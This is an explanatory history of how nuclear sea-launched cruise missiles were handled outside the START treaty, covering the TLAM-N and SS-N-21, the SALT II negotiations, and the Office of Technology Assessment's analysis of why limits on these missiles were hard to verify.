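# Nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles and the START treaty: how an uncounted class of weapons was handled by political declarations

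## What START counted and what a sea-launched cruise missile is

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) committed the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their long-range nuclear forces. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991. By the time it came into force in 1994, the Soviet Union had broken up and its successor states had joined as parties. The treaty expired in 2009, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022). It covered "strategic offensive arms", meaning land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers.

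The *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (START) runs to several hundred pages with its annexes and protocols, and it regulates small details. For example, neither side could keep more than two ballistic missile submarines in dry dock within five kilometres of any one submarine base, or put more than 20 ICBMs and SLBMs on static display after signature. But the treaty set no limit on nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs), which both navies had and which could fly about 2,500 kilometres from a ship or submarine to a target on land. Each government instead made a separate statement that it would deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear SLCMs. These statements were "politically binding", meaning that a government that broke its word would face political consequences but would not have broken international law.

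### How a cruise missile differs from a ballistic missile

The US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to the treaty, distinguishes ballistic missiles from cruise missiles by how they fly. A ballistic missile has "a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path". Its rocket motors burn for the first few minutes, then the warhead coasts up out of the atmosphere and back down to its target. A cruise missile "sustains flight through the use of aerodynamic lift", so it needs wings, air and an engine that runs until it reaches its target.

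The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised the US Congress on technical questions. Its *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992) gives "pilotless jet aircraft" as another name for cruise missiles. The layout fits that name, with the warhead and guidance in the nose, the engine in the tail, and fuel filling most of the space between.

A sea-launched cruise missile also flies at about the speed of an airliner, because going faster would burn too much fuel. By OTA's figures, it needs roughly an hour to cover 500 miles (800 kilometres), so a flight to full range would take around three hours. A ballistic missile from a Soviet submarine could be launched from much farther away and still leave the United States 15 minutes of warning or less. The cruise missile is slower, but it is much harder for radar and infrared sensors to detect than a bomber, because it is small, has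 a weak engine, and flies low over the sea and then follows the terrain.

An SLCM is far smaller than the ICBMs that START classed as "heavy", a category whose threshold was a launch weight of 106,000 kilograms (or a similarly large payload). The American SLCM, the Tomahawk, weighs 1,315 kilograms without its booster rocket, according to *Tomahawk*, an entry in the missile database of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. At that weight, eighty Tomahawks together would weigh less than the threshold for one heavy ICBM.

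SLCMs also differ from ICBMs and SLBMs in their launchers. An ICBM is launched from a silo or a special truck or railcar, and an SLBM from a tube made for it. START did not allow launchers that could fire several types of these missiles interchangeably, so a silo for one type could not be used for another unless its owner converted it. SLCMs are not tied to one kind of launcher. American surface ships fired Tomahawks from armoured boxes of four tubes on deck, or from blocks of 32 or 64 vertical cells set into the hull, and the same cells held air-defence missiles. Attack submarines fired them through their torpedo tubes, though some boats of the Los Angeles class also had 12 vertical tubes for Tomahawk alone. An observer looking down at a closed hatch could not tell what was under it. Nuclear missiles were typically a very small fraction of a ship's cruise missile load.

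### TLAM-N and SS-N-21

The two long-range nuclear SLCMs in 1991 were the American TLAM-N, the nuclear land-attack version of the Tomahawk, and the Soviet RK-55 Granat, which NATO called the SS-N-21 "Sampson". The table's dimensions, ranges and yields come from the Tomahawk entry and CSIS's *RK-55 Granat (SS-N-21)*, and its carriers and dates come from OTA.

| | TLAM-N | SS-N-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.55 m (6.25 m with booster) | 8.09 m |
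| Diameter | 0.52 m | 0.51 m |
| Launch weight | 1,315 kg without booster | 1,700 kg |
| Range | 2,500 km | 2,400 km |
| Warhead | one, 200 kilotons | one, 200 kilotons |
| Carriers | surface ships and attack submarines | submarines only |
| First deployment | 1983 | 1987 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. OTA put the maximum range of both missiles at roughly 2,500 to 3,000 kilometres; the lower figure is about the distance from London to Moscow. The US Navy says the nuclear Tomahawk entered service in 1984. CSIS gives the same year for the Soviet SS-N-21, but OTA gives 1987. OTA's date is probably more reliable, since its paper is the public summary of a classified study finished in 1991. The navy planned to build 758 TLAM-Ns, but far fewer were produced, and sources differ slightly on the number. CSIS counts 367, while *US Navy Instruction Confirms Retirement of Nuclear Tomahawk Cruise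 Missile* (Kristensen, 2013) gives 350.

The diameter matters most because, at just over half a metre, both missiles fit a standard torpedo tube. OTA thought the Soviet navy could adapt any vessel with such a tube to fire the SS-N-21. The Pentagon's candidates included Akula- and Victor-class attack submarines and the "Yankee Notch", an old ballistic missile submarine with its middle rebuilt to carry cruise missiles.

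When a Tomahawk is launched underwater, a rocket booster drives it up and clear of the surface. Protective covers fall away, and fins, wings and an air inlet unfold. The booster burns out and drops off, a small turbofan engine starts, and the missile descends to its cruising height. TLAM-N used inertial navigation, which calculates position from the missile's own movements, and terrain contour matching, which compares the height of the ground below with a stored map. CSIS estimates its accuracy at 80 metres, meaning half the missiles would land within that distance of the aim point. OTA thought that with a nuclear warhead, this might be accurate enough to destroy even a hardened missile silo.

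A conventional warhead has to land much closer to its target than a nuclear one. The conventional land-attack Tomahawks, built on much the same airframe as the nuclear version, so had an extra guidance system that compared a view of the target area with a stored image and reduced the error to less than 10 metres. The TLAM-C carried a single 1,000-pound warhead, and the TLAM-D carried 166 bomblets. Both had a much shorter range than the nuclear version. CSIS gives the TLAM-C a range of 1,300 kilometres from a ship and 925 from a submarine. The range was shorter partly because the bulky warhead left less room for fuel, and OTA expected a planned change to a lighter, smaller warhead to increase it by about half. A third conventional version, for use against ships, had a range of 460 kilometres.

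The versions of the Tomahawk looked much alike from the outside. They differed mostly in the front end, and the US Navy received every missile sealed in a canister or capsule that doubled as its launch tube. OTA knew of no conventional version of the long-range Soviet SS-N-21, though CSIS lists a high-explosive warhead for it. But most of the Soviet navy's many anti-ship cruise missiles could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Nearly all of those had ranges under 600 kilometres, which both governments used as the dividing line between short and long range.

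### The limits

START brought the two sides down in three steps, counted from the day the treaty came into force.

| Limit for each side | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Warheads attributed to them | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| of which on ICBMs and SLBMs | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |

The last column gives the treaty's central limits: 1,600 delivery vehicles (the missiles and aircraft that carry warheads to their targets) and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles. A side that reached the ballistic missile limit had 1,100 warheads left for its bombers. Within these totals, the treaty set smaller limits, including 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs and 154 heavy ICBMs with a total of 1,540 warheads. It also capped throw-weight, the total payload that a side's ballistic missiles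 could lift, at 3,600 metric tons.

### Why the treaty counted launchers and attributed warheads

The definitions annex makes the "warhead" in those limits "a unit of account". Nobody was going to open every missile and count the warheads inside. Launchers were easier to count, because a silo takes months to dig and stays where it is, and a submarine's missile hatches show up in satellite photographs. So the negotiators counted the launchers, assumed that each one held a missile, and assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads.

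Article III of the treaty sets out when a launcher began to count and how many warheads each missile counted for. A silo counted once its owner had finished digging and poured the concrete, or 12 months after the digging began, whichever came first. A submarine's missile tubes counted from the day the submarine was launched. A launcher still counted as full after its missile was removed. For existing missile types, the two sides listed the number of warheads in a shared database. For a new type, the number was normally the most reentry vehicles (the casings that bring warheads back through the atmosphere) that the missile had carried in a flight test. The limits on heavy ICBMs, 154 missiles and 1,540 warheads, reflect a count of ten warheads per missile.

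Under this attribution rule, each carrier counted as a set number of warheads, regardless of how many it actually carried. A ballistic missile could carry fewer warheads than the treaty attributed to it, but not more. Within limits, a side could reduce a missile's attributed number and get credit for the reduction.

START counted bomber weapons far more loosely. An American heavy bomber equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could be equipped for up to 20. A Soviet one counted as eight and could be equipped for up to 16. The agreed total therefore left out half the weapons on a fully loaded cruise missile bomber. These discounts covered the first 150 American and the first 180 Soviet aircraft, and any beyond that counted as the number of missiles for which they were actually equipped. A bomber with only nuclear bombs and short-range missiles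 counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

Air-launched missiles also raised the problem of telling nuclear ones from conventional ones. START counted as nuclear any long-range type first flight-tested from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988. A later type was exempt only if it was non-nuclear and visibly different from the nuclear ones. The same rule at sea would have meant that every conventional land-attack Tomahawk counted as nuclear. The annex defines 124 terms, including "cruise missile" and "air-launched cruise missile", but not "sea-launched cruise missile".

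### How each side could check

A verified limit lets a government plan against the largest force its rival is allowed, instead of the largest it can imagine. Verification is meant to make it likely that the other side would discover a violation big enough to matter in time to respond.

START relied on two kinds of checking. The older was national technical means, a deliberately vague term for a state's own intelligence systems, such as photographic reconnaissance satellites. Much of what the term covers is secret. These systems work from outside the other country and don't need its permission, but they can detect only what it leaves in view. Each party therefore promised not to interfere with the other's systems and not to hide things from them, with some exceptions, such as ordinary shelters over weapons. Each also had to broadcast the measurements from its ballistic missile tests, mostly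 without encryption, and hand over the recordings afterwards.

On-site inspections filled some of the gaps. Each side sent inspectors to the other's territory under rules that set out where they could go and what they could see. They could compare the missiles and bombers at a base with the declared numbers, watch weapons being destroyed, and monitor what left certain missile factories. They could also inspect the front end of a deployed ballistic missile to confirm that it held no more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to it. The hosts could cover the reentry vehicles so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

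The annex lists 19 kinds of facility, from ICBM bases and bomber airfields to test ranges and static displays. It includes submarine bases, which it defines as the home ports of ballistic missile submarines. The list does not include surface warships or attack submarines, the vessels that carried Tomahawks.

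## From SALT II to deadlock in the START talks, 1972–1990

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which restricted missile defences and froze the number of ballistic missile launchers. In June, Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked Congress for $1.3 billion for new strategic weapons. The request included $20 million for a "submarine-launched cruise missile", which was the start of the American missile that START would leave out.

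The US Navy had sent nuclear cruise missiles to sea before. *Political and Technical Verification Issues of Limitations on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (Myers, 1989) describes Regulus I, a missile ten metres long with a range of 600 miles (970 kilometres). It entered service in 1955, and the navy gave it up by 1964 in favour of ballistic missiles, which reached their targets faster and were harder to stop. A jet engine only 12 inches (30 centimetres) across and the terrain-matching guidance that TLAM-N later used revived the idea. Laird proposed a missile 32 inches in diameter. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the navy, wanted one that existing submarines could fire from their torpedo tubes, so the diameter came down to 21 inches, which made every attack submarine a possible carrier.

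Laird's reasons are less clear. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, drew on congressional hearings and press reports and concluded that neither Laird nor John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, had a convincing rationale. Foster worried that Soviet air-defence missiles might become able to shoot down ballistic warheads, and he wanted a weapon that approached at low altitude. Laird believed that the Soviet Union was seeking strategic superiority and wanted to show that the United States would keep pace.

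But Huisken also found clear evidence that the missile was partly a "bargaining chip". The Soviet navy already had shorter-range cruise missiles, which Soviet negotiators had refused to discuss early in SALT I. American officials concluded that the Soviets would keep refusing until the United States had similar weapons to trade. Myers adds that Laird credited American progress on missile defence with getting Moscow to sign the treaty limiting such defences, and hoped cruise missiles would have the same effect.

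The missile was probably in part a bargaining chip. But some early supporters argued that cruise missiles would be so difficult to verify that SALT would probably never count them, which was a reason to keep the missile rather than trade it. Support for keeping it grew as the missile improved.

### The quarrel after Vladivostok

Cruise missiles hardly came up again in the talks until the autumn of 1974. That November, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met at Vladivostok to settle the outline of a second treaty, SALT II. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and up to 1,320 of the launchers could hold missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The two leaders also agreed to count bomber-carried missiles with a range over 600 kilometres. The Soviets took this to include cruise missiles, but the Americans said it meant only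 ballistic missiles.

Huisken thinks the Soviets were right, and his reasoning is hard to fault. The United States was developing an air-launched cruise missile and had no plans for a long-range ballistic missile launched from a bomber, so on the American reading Ford had accepted a limit on a weapon he did not intend to build. The best evidence for the American side is that Washington first offered the limit in return for new limits on heavy Soviet ICBMs, which it did not get. Ford and Henry Kissinger, his Secretary of State, always denied that they had agreed to restrict cruise missiles.

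The US government's history of SALT II, published with the treaty text, lists cruise missiles as one of two major issues on which the sides fundamentally disagreed. The other was the Backfire, a Soviet medium bomber that the United States wanted to count as strategic and the Soviet Union did not.

The argument soon spread to missiles at sea. The table follows Huisken's account, with American distances converted to kilometres.

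| Date | Whose terms | Terms for sea-launched cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|
| September 1975 | American | Cruise missiles allowed above the Vladivostok ceilings, in equal number to Backfires; range line between about 1,500 and 2,000 km |
| January 1976 | American | Range up to about 1,900 km; no more than 200 ships as carriers |
| January 1976 | Soviet | None with a range over 600 km |
| March 1976 | Soviet | All those with a range over 600 km count towards the 2,400 |
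| September 1977 | Agreed in outline | None deployed with a range over 600 km for three years; testing allowed |

In Moscow in January 1976, Kissinger tried to keep long-range SLCMs on 25 surface ships, with ten launchers each, but the Soviets refused. According to Huisken's reconstruction, Kissinger then accepted a package that included the ban the Soviets wanted, subject to approval at home. The Pentagon opposed the package, and in February the United States proposed leaving both cruise missiles and the Backfire to a later treaty. Long-range SLCMs had come close to being banned seven or eight years before the US Navy first deployed them.

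The sea-launched missile seems to have survived because the Pentagon valued it more than it had in 1972, not because limits would have been hard to verify. That January the Americans had themselves proposed limits that, in Huisken's assessment, neither side could have checked. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense until November 1975, had resisted concessions because he saw a major conventional role for cruise missiles, and several European allies had become interested in a ground-launched version. In 1976 the Pentagon also moved the sea-launched missile from the "strategic" category to the "theatre" one, meaning it was now intended for a war in Europe, but the Soviets kept demanding limits.

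### What the SALT II protocol barred

Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty was to run until the end of 1985. An attached protocol, which was to expire on 31 December 1981, covered the weapons on which the two sides could agree only for a short time. In Article II of the protocol, each side promised not to deploy cruise missiles "capable of a range in excess of 600 kilometers" on launchers at sea or on land. Both sides could still test such missiles to any range, as long as they did not carry several independently aimed warheads.

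The ban covered cruise missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads. Soviet negotiators had pointed out in October 1978 that the two types of missile would be hard to tell apart. Two months later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, insisted that the limits cover both, and the Americans accepted. This removed the need to know which warhead a missile carried, since any deployed missile of that range would be a violation.

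The concession barely constrained the US Navy. American officials argued that the United States could not have broken the ban before 1982, and the first nuclear Tomahawks did not reach the fleet until 1983 or 1984. Critics worried more about the precedent. The Soviets had wanted the ban in the treaty itself and openly expected to extend it, while European governments feared that political pressure would make it permanent.

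The protocol never came into force. It depended on the treaty, and in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on it. Both governments said they would observe the treaty anyway, but the protocol's expiry date passed before a nuclear Tomahawk was ready to deploy.

The 600-kilometre line lasted much longer. In the agreed statements to the treaty, the two sides defined range as the distance a missile could cover before it ran out of fuel, measured over the Earth's surface. The figure came from the Vladivostok talks, where it applied to missiles on aircraft. Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation from April 1989, gives a Soviet reason for it in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. He writes that 600 kilometres was the greatest distance at which Soviet fighters could intercept an attacker, while ground-based defences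 reached 400 kilometres. An aircraft with a longer-range missile could launch it before the fighters arrived. Nazarkin was explaining the 1990 Soviet position on air-launched missiles, so his account is only indirect evidence for why the line also applied to ships in 1979.

A 600-kilometre range threshold also suited the Soviet fleet. Myers cites an estimate that it would exempt more than 2,700 Soviet sea-launched missiles. Western reference books gave the land-attack version of one old type, the SS-N-3, a range of more than 740 kilometres, but Moscow had apparently never confirmed that any of its older missiles could fly beyond 600. A limit would therefore have covered only two Soviet types, the new SS-N-21 and the larger SS-NX-24, which was still in development, but every American land-attack Tomahawk, nuclear or conventional.

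### The argument over military value

In 1984 the US House of Representatives voted to hold back the nuclear Tomahawk unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had deployed something similar. The Senate rejected its own version of the restriction, and the navy began deploying the missile in the last week of June. By the late 1980s, the navy had a much fuller case for it than Laird had offered.

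Myers summarises an article by Admiral Mustin, the deputy chief of naval operations for plans and policy. Mustin argued that the Soviet Union could not hope to target all the navy's nuclear Tomahawks in advance, because they were spread over many vessels around the world. He also argued that SLCMs were needed in Europe, since the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had just abolished the American land-based missiles that could reach Soviet territory from Western Europe. Without SLCMs, only vulnerable aircraft would be left between short-range battlefield weapons and the intercontinental forces. Mustin also thought that the missiles would let the United States prolong a war or carry it to other regions if the Warsaw Pact broke through in Germany. In effect, he was arguing for a nuclear reserve that would survive the opening battles and still be available weeks later.

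Defenders of the missile could also argue that its slowness made it a poor choice for destroying Soviet weapons before they could be used. Huisken estimated that the air-launched version would arrive five to ten hours after the order to attack. Some American analysts answered that a few missiles, too small and low-flying for radar to detect, might be enough for a surprise attack on the leadership in Washington. Myers reports that critics such as Theodore Postol wanted to ban all nuclear SLCMs for that reason.

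Other American critics thought that a navy without nuclear weapons would suit the United States better. It had the stronger fleet and could expect to win a conventional war at sea. Nuclear warheads helped the weaker side, because a single hit could destroy an aircraft carrier. The United States was also vulnerable to attack from the sea. Huisken notes that it faces open ocean, that much of its population lives in coastal cities, and that it had let its air defences run down. If both sides kept nuclear SLCMs, American cities would be exposed to a weapon that the United States had done much to introduce. Myers points out, however, that a Soviet submarine would risk being sunk before it came within range of the American coast.

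I find the critics stronger on the war at sea and Mustin stronger on Europe.

A ban would have made carriers and ports safer, but it would not have replaced the missiles NATO had just lost under the INF Treaty.

The Soviets argued that any missile that could hit Soviet territory was strategic, wherever it was based. They had said the same since 1970 about some 700 American nuclear-capable aircraft in and around Europe. A TLAM-N on a submarine off the Soviet coast could destroy the same target as an ICBM in North Dakota. But the Soviets did not apply this test consistently. They had kept their own naval cruise missiles out of SALT I, and they insisted that the Backfire bomber was not strategic even though it could reach the United States with aerial refuelling.

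Soviet planners also had a practical worry about numbers. Around 1979 the US Navy openly planned to put two or three nuclear missiles on each of its nearly 100 planned attack submarines, for a total of 200 to 300. Huisken pointed out that Soviet planners could never rule out a full load of 20 or more on many of the boats, and that the total would pass 2,000 if all of them carried that many. American officials saw this uncertainty as an advantage because it might push Moscow into spending heavily on defence. Huisken doubted that it would change Soviet naval plans much, since the Soviet navy already hunted American attack submarines to protect its own ballistic missile submarines.

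### The Washington formula and the Soviet numbers

By the time Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Washington in December 1987, the two sides had accepted START's central limits, including the ceiling of 6,000 warheads. In their joint statement they promised to find "a mutually acceptable solution" to limiting long-range nuclear SLCMs. These missiles would have ceilings separate from the 6,000, and the two governments would look together for ways to verify them. The Soviets had thus given up on counting SLCMs with the other strategic weapons, and the Americans had accepted that there should be a limit.

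In February 1988, Moscow proposed limiting each side to 1,000 SLCMs with a range over 600 kilometres, of which no more than 400 could be nuclear. The Soviets had earlier proposed confining SLCMs to certain classes of ship but dropped that idea.

The proposed ceilings would have cut the planned conventional Tomahawk force more deeply than the nuclear one. The US Navy wanted about 4,000 Tomahawks of all versions, including 758 TLAM-Ns. The offer allowed 400 nuclear missiles, a little over half the number planned. If the Navy had used that full allowance, it could have had only 600 conventional missiles, against a plan for more than 3,200. Some of the planned conventional missiles were the shorter-range anti-ship version, which might have escaped the limit. Myers adds that only a fraction of 600 missiles would be at sea at any one time, too few to make much difference in a regional war.

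The United States refused any limit on conventional SLCMs and rejected a limit on nuclear ones as unverifiable. In effect, American negotiators required a way to verify ceilings before agreeing to them, while the Soviets would not agree to START without an SLCM agreement.

### "Not strategic" and "not verifiable"

The Americans refused to include SLCMs in START both because they considered the missiles non-strategic and because they thought limits on them could not be verified. These objections did not fit together well, since a good enough inspection scheme would remove the second but not the first.

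The claim that the missiles were not strategic was the weaker of the two. Laird had asked for the missile as a strategic weapon, and its new label in 1976 did not change its range. Mustin himself called it a "credible and significant component of nuclear deterrence" that could threaten targets in the Soviet homeland. The label described how the navy intended to use the missile, in a European war and with most of the submarines busy on other duties, but a Soviet planner had no reason to rely on that intention. The argument was much stronger for conventional Tomahawks, which the navy wanted for regional wars and attacks on ships.

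Officers had a more serious case on verification. They argued that the missiles were too small to count with confidence, that nuclear and conventional versions looked alike, and that a crew or depot might secretly convert one into the other. Yet Myers, himself a navy lieutenant, concluded that no technical barrier ruled out verification. He thought that whether a treaty was verifiable "enough" was a political decision, and he advised the navy to defend the missile on its military usefulness instead.

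Earlier American behaviour gives some support to his view. In 1976 Washington proposed limits on cruise missiles that it could not have verified, and in 1979 it accepted the SALT II protocol without inspections. The protocol is an imperfect comparison, because one photograph of a deployed missile could expose a breach of a total ban, whereas a ceiling of 400 requires a count. The bargaining over aircraft is a better comparison. The United States at first wanted to be free to put conventional cruise missiles on aircraft other than heavy bombers, outside the limits. It gave up this exemption because the Soviets might have used it to arm Backfires with disguised nuclear missiles. Washington therefore accepted restrictions on conventional weapons to make a limit on air-launched missiles verifiable, but would not do the same at sea.

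Inspections would also have conflicted with the navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. The policy made it easier to visit ports in countries that objected to such weapons, and it kept information from terrorists. Myers believed that inspection could work, but he thought the policy too valuable to give up.

Verification was therefore a real obstacle to limiting nuclear missiles while leaving thousands of similar conventional ones unlimited. But it was such a large obstacle because the navy rejected the two obvious ways to reduce it, which were to limit the conventional missiles too or to let inspectors aboard. Mustin would accept at most a declared limit, which would require neither.

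### Bargaining up to the June 1990 summit

SLCMs were only one cause of the deadlock. The Soviets had also refused to conclude START unless the United States promised to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 for a fixed number of years. Nazarkin calls this link between offensive and defensive weapons the main hurdle. At a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989, Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, dropped the demand for a binding promise, and the talks could move on to the remaining issues.

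Nazarkin called sea-launched missiles a Soviet "headache" because the Americans were ahead in them. By his account, the United States was now prepared to limit them outside the treaty. Moscow accepted this but wanted the limit to be legally binding. Nazarkin and Richard Burt, the chief American negotiator, discussed possible solutions informally, without committing their governments. Someone leaked the conversation, and the *New York Times* reported in December 1989 that the Soviets were softening their position. Nazarkin was reprimanded for going beyond his instructions, although he says the final settlement followed the lines he and Burt had discussed.

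Neither negotiator had much freedom. Oleg Baklanov, who oversaw defence in the Communist Party's Central Committee, opposed START altogether and attacked it at a meeting of senior officials on 30 March 1990. In Washington, the administration repeatedly rejected tentative deals Burt had reached, often on the instructions of Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser.

The 600-kilometre line caused another crisis, this time over air-launched missiles, when James Baker, the American Secretary of State, came to Moscow in May 1990. The Americans had wanted to count only those with a range above 1,500 kilometres, then 1,000, and Baker's final offer was 800. They were developing a conventional missile, Tacit Rainbow, with exactly that range. Shevardnadze and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev refused to go above 600. Early on 19 May, a few hours before he was due to leave, Baker accepted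 their figure, and in return the Soviets accepted his assurance that Tacit Rainbow would never carry a nuclear warhead. The Soviets still wanted a legally binding limit on sea-launched missiles, but they would settle for an assurance there too.

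## Why the missiles were hard to count from factory to ship, 1988–1991

American negotiators kept nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs) out of START partly because, they said, nobody could verify a limit on them. Two congressional committees had asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) how the United States could monitor START, and OTA devoted one of the resulting studies to these missiles, finishing the classified version in July 1991. The study mainly considered a hypothetical treaty that banned producing, storing or deploying nuclear SLCMs but let both navies keep their conventional ones. OTA traced a missile's path from the factory to the ship and worked out how a determined Soviet cheater could hide it at each stage.

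### From the factory to the store

Cruise missile plants are hard to identify in satellite photographs because they may look like any other light industry, and the finished missiles travel in vehicles of no distinctive size or shape. American inspectors at the declared plants could have watched what came out, but they could not have told from the outside of an airframe whether it would carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The Soviets could also have evaded the inspectors by building missiles in a hidden plant or by keeping back some made before the treaty took effect. Another source of engines and guidance systems was air-launched cruise missiles, whose production START did not restrict.

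Flight tests were not much easier to watch. A navy normally tests a long-range missile over its full range, which gives satellites a chance to see it, but it can instead fly the missile a shorter distance, or in circles over a small area while no satellite is overhead. Engineers can also run the engine indoors. START's rule on broadcasting test measurements did not extend to cruise missiles, and the United States had not wanted it to. Inspectors at a test range would have faced a further problem, because a legal test of a conventional missile also tests much of what a nuclear one needs, including the airframe, the engine and most of the guidance.

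Warhead fitting seems a better stage for counting the missiles, because only a few places did this work. Satellites might detect signs of the guards and safety measures around nuclear warheads, but OTA thought a determined government could hide these signs. It could also move the work to another military base or even a civilian factory. The warheads could come from secret production at a legal warhead plant, or from air-launched missiles. Such evasion would loosen the government's control over the weapons, possibly increase the risk of accidents, and carry a risk of exposure.

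Inspectors at the declared sites would have made this riskier, but the Soviets would have gained the same rights of access as the Americans. The US Navy fitted its nuclear warheads inside its own weapon-handling areas, where Soviet inspectors could have learned a good deal and got in the way. OTA observed that inspections generally become more intrusive as the objects being inspected get smaller.

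A finished missile could then sit in a conventional missile plant, on an undeclared base or in an industrial building. Satellites cannot see through roofs, so the treaty might have let inspectors demand to visit any suspicious site at short notice. OTA expected little from such visits. Inspectors would take at least several hours to arrive, and their hosts could delay them further by inventing a fault in the aircraft. The United States would probably have insisted on a right to refuse some visits to protect its secret sites, and the Soviets could have used the same right. Trained United Nations inspectors were having trouble finding weapons in Iraq at the time, even though Iraq had just lost a war and was threatened with reprisals if it did not cooperate.

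### Loading and life at sea

Loading a missile onto a ship takes little more than a crane. Crews can do it at a pier, from a floating dock or from a supply vessel, in a home port or a foreign one. Loading one onto a submarine probably looks the same as loading a torpedo, so analysts might have satellite photographs of the whole process and still not know what had gone aboard. Inspectors on shore could open a random sample of the canisters, which would discourage a navy from loading illegal missiles in the usual places. But the navy could still load them at an undeclared port or transfer them at sea. It could also keep them in a warehouse until a crisis. OTA estimated that ships already in port would then need only hours to load them.

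Satellites were more useful for counting ships with suitable launchers, which could give an upper limit on how many missiles a navy could have at sea. That limit would have been very high for the American fleet. At the time of OTA's study, 35 surface ships and 55 submarines could fire Tomahawks, and the navy planned to increase those numbers to 99 and about 90. To find out what was in the tubes, someone would have had to go aboard with a radiation detector or open the missile up. A cheater might still keep spare missiles below deck, though OTA thought this plausible only on ships that could move them between decks, such as aircraft carriers.

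All of these tricks were possible, but not necessarily likely. A hidden force would need secret plants, storage sites and crews, and any of the people involved might talk. OTA gives the example of Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme, which came to light in the summer of 1991. According to press reports, one clue was particles in the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had released the previous winter, and a defector later confirmed the programme. Similar luck might have exposed a secret Soviet missile force, but an American president could hardly have relied on it.

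### The missing choke point

Ballistic missiles are easier to count partly because many of them pass through a choke point, a facility the producer cannot easily bypass. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20, a mobile ballistic missile that could reach all of Western Europe. Workers at a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, joined the missile's first-stage motor to its upper stages, and the treaty let American inspectors watch the plant's gates continuously. The plant also assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed, so the inspectors X-rayed part of each missile in its canister and checked its length and diameter. Soviet inspectors had a matching post in Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the banned American Pershing II.

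A second missile assembly plant like the one at Votkinsk would have been hard to build and hide. Cruise missiles needed no comparable plant, and the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a determined cheater could bypass every test and facility between the factory and the ship. The need for such a plant depended partly on the missile's size and partly on how the producer chose to assemble it. The American Peacekeeper, a much larger missile, had no final assembly plant either, because crews put it together in its silo.

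The INF Treaty also banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These included a land-based Tomahawk, which had no choke point in its production either. The negotiators dealt with this by banning nuclear and conventional versions together and requiring both sides to eliminate all the launchers. After that, a single photograph of a missile or launcher could prove a violation, without anyone checking the type of warhead. Hidden missiles would also have been less useful, because neither side could legally keep launchers ready for them.

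Both sides gave up little by accepting the ban, because neither had a conventional version in service on land. OTA also suspected that American officials tolerated more doubt about ground-launched cruise missiles than they would about sea-launched ones, because the Soviet ground-launched missiles did not threaten the United States itself.

Applying the same solution at sea would have meant far greater losses for the US Navy. The Navy would have given up its conventional Tomahawks, and their launchers also fired air-defence missiles and torpedoes. A treaty that spared the conventional missiles would have left factories, test ranges and trained crews in place, and a country that cheated could have used them for nuclear missiles.

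### Conventional twins and conversion

Secret conversion of the long-range missiles of 1991 was less of a danger than officers had warned. According to the unclassified reports OTA used, neither the Tomahawk nor the SS-N-21 could be fitted with a different kind of warhead without major work at a factory. The more realistic worry was that a factory might use conventional parts to build a nuclear missile from the start. By OTA's account, secret production was somewhat harder for the Soviets because they had no conventional version of the SS-N-21. The United States could have hidden cheating more easily because it had a large conventional programme.

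OTA thought secretly switching warheads would be especially easy on Soviet anti-ship missiles built to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, such as the SS-N-12 and SS-N-19. These missiles mattered a great deal to a treaty that banned nuclear missiles of every range, but much less to one that covered only those with ranges above 600 kilometres.

OTA worried more about missiles not yet built. One possible design would let a crew replace the whole warhead section at sea. Another would use an insertable nuclear component, a small nuclear device that turns a specially designed conventional warhead into a nuclear one. Even a thorough search might miss such a component, because a crew could hide it almost anywhere on a ship and easily shield its radiation. Inspectors would do better to X-ray a random sample of missiles for signs of a warhead designed to accept the component.

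A future treaty would therefore probably have to ban convertible missiles. OTA called such a ban necessary but "far from sufficient", since the Soviets could still develop a convertible missile in secret. It suggested a modest research programme to find out whether engineers could design a cruise missile that provably could not be converted.

### Inspectors aboard

The US Navy's best-known objection to inspection was that it would undermine the policy of neither confirming nor denying that any ship carried nuclear weapons. An inspector who found a nuclear Tomahawk aboard a ship would have ended that secrecy, at least with respect to Moscow. The policy eased port visits, kept information from terrorists, and let warships sail through waters that other countries had declared free of nuclear weapons. Critics replied that it also harmed relations with other countries. New Zealand had closed its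 ports to American ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons, which led to a breach with Washington, and one analyst also blamed the policy for friction with Australia, China and Denmark.

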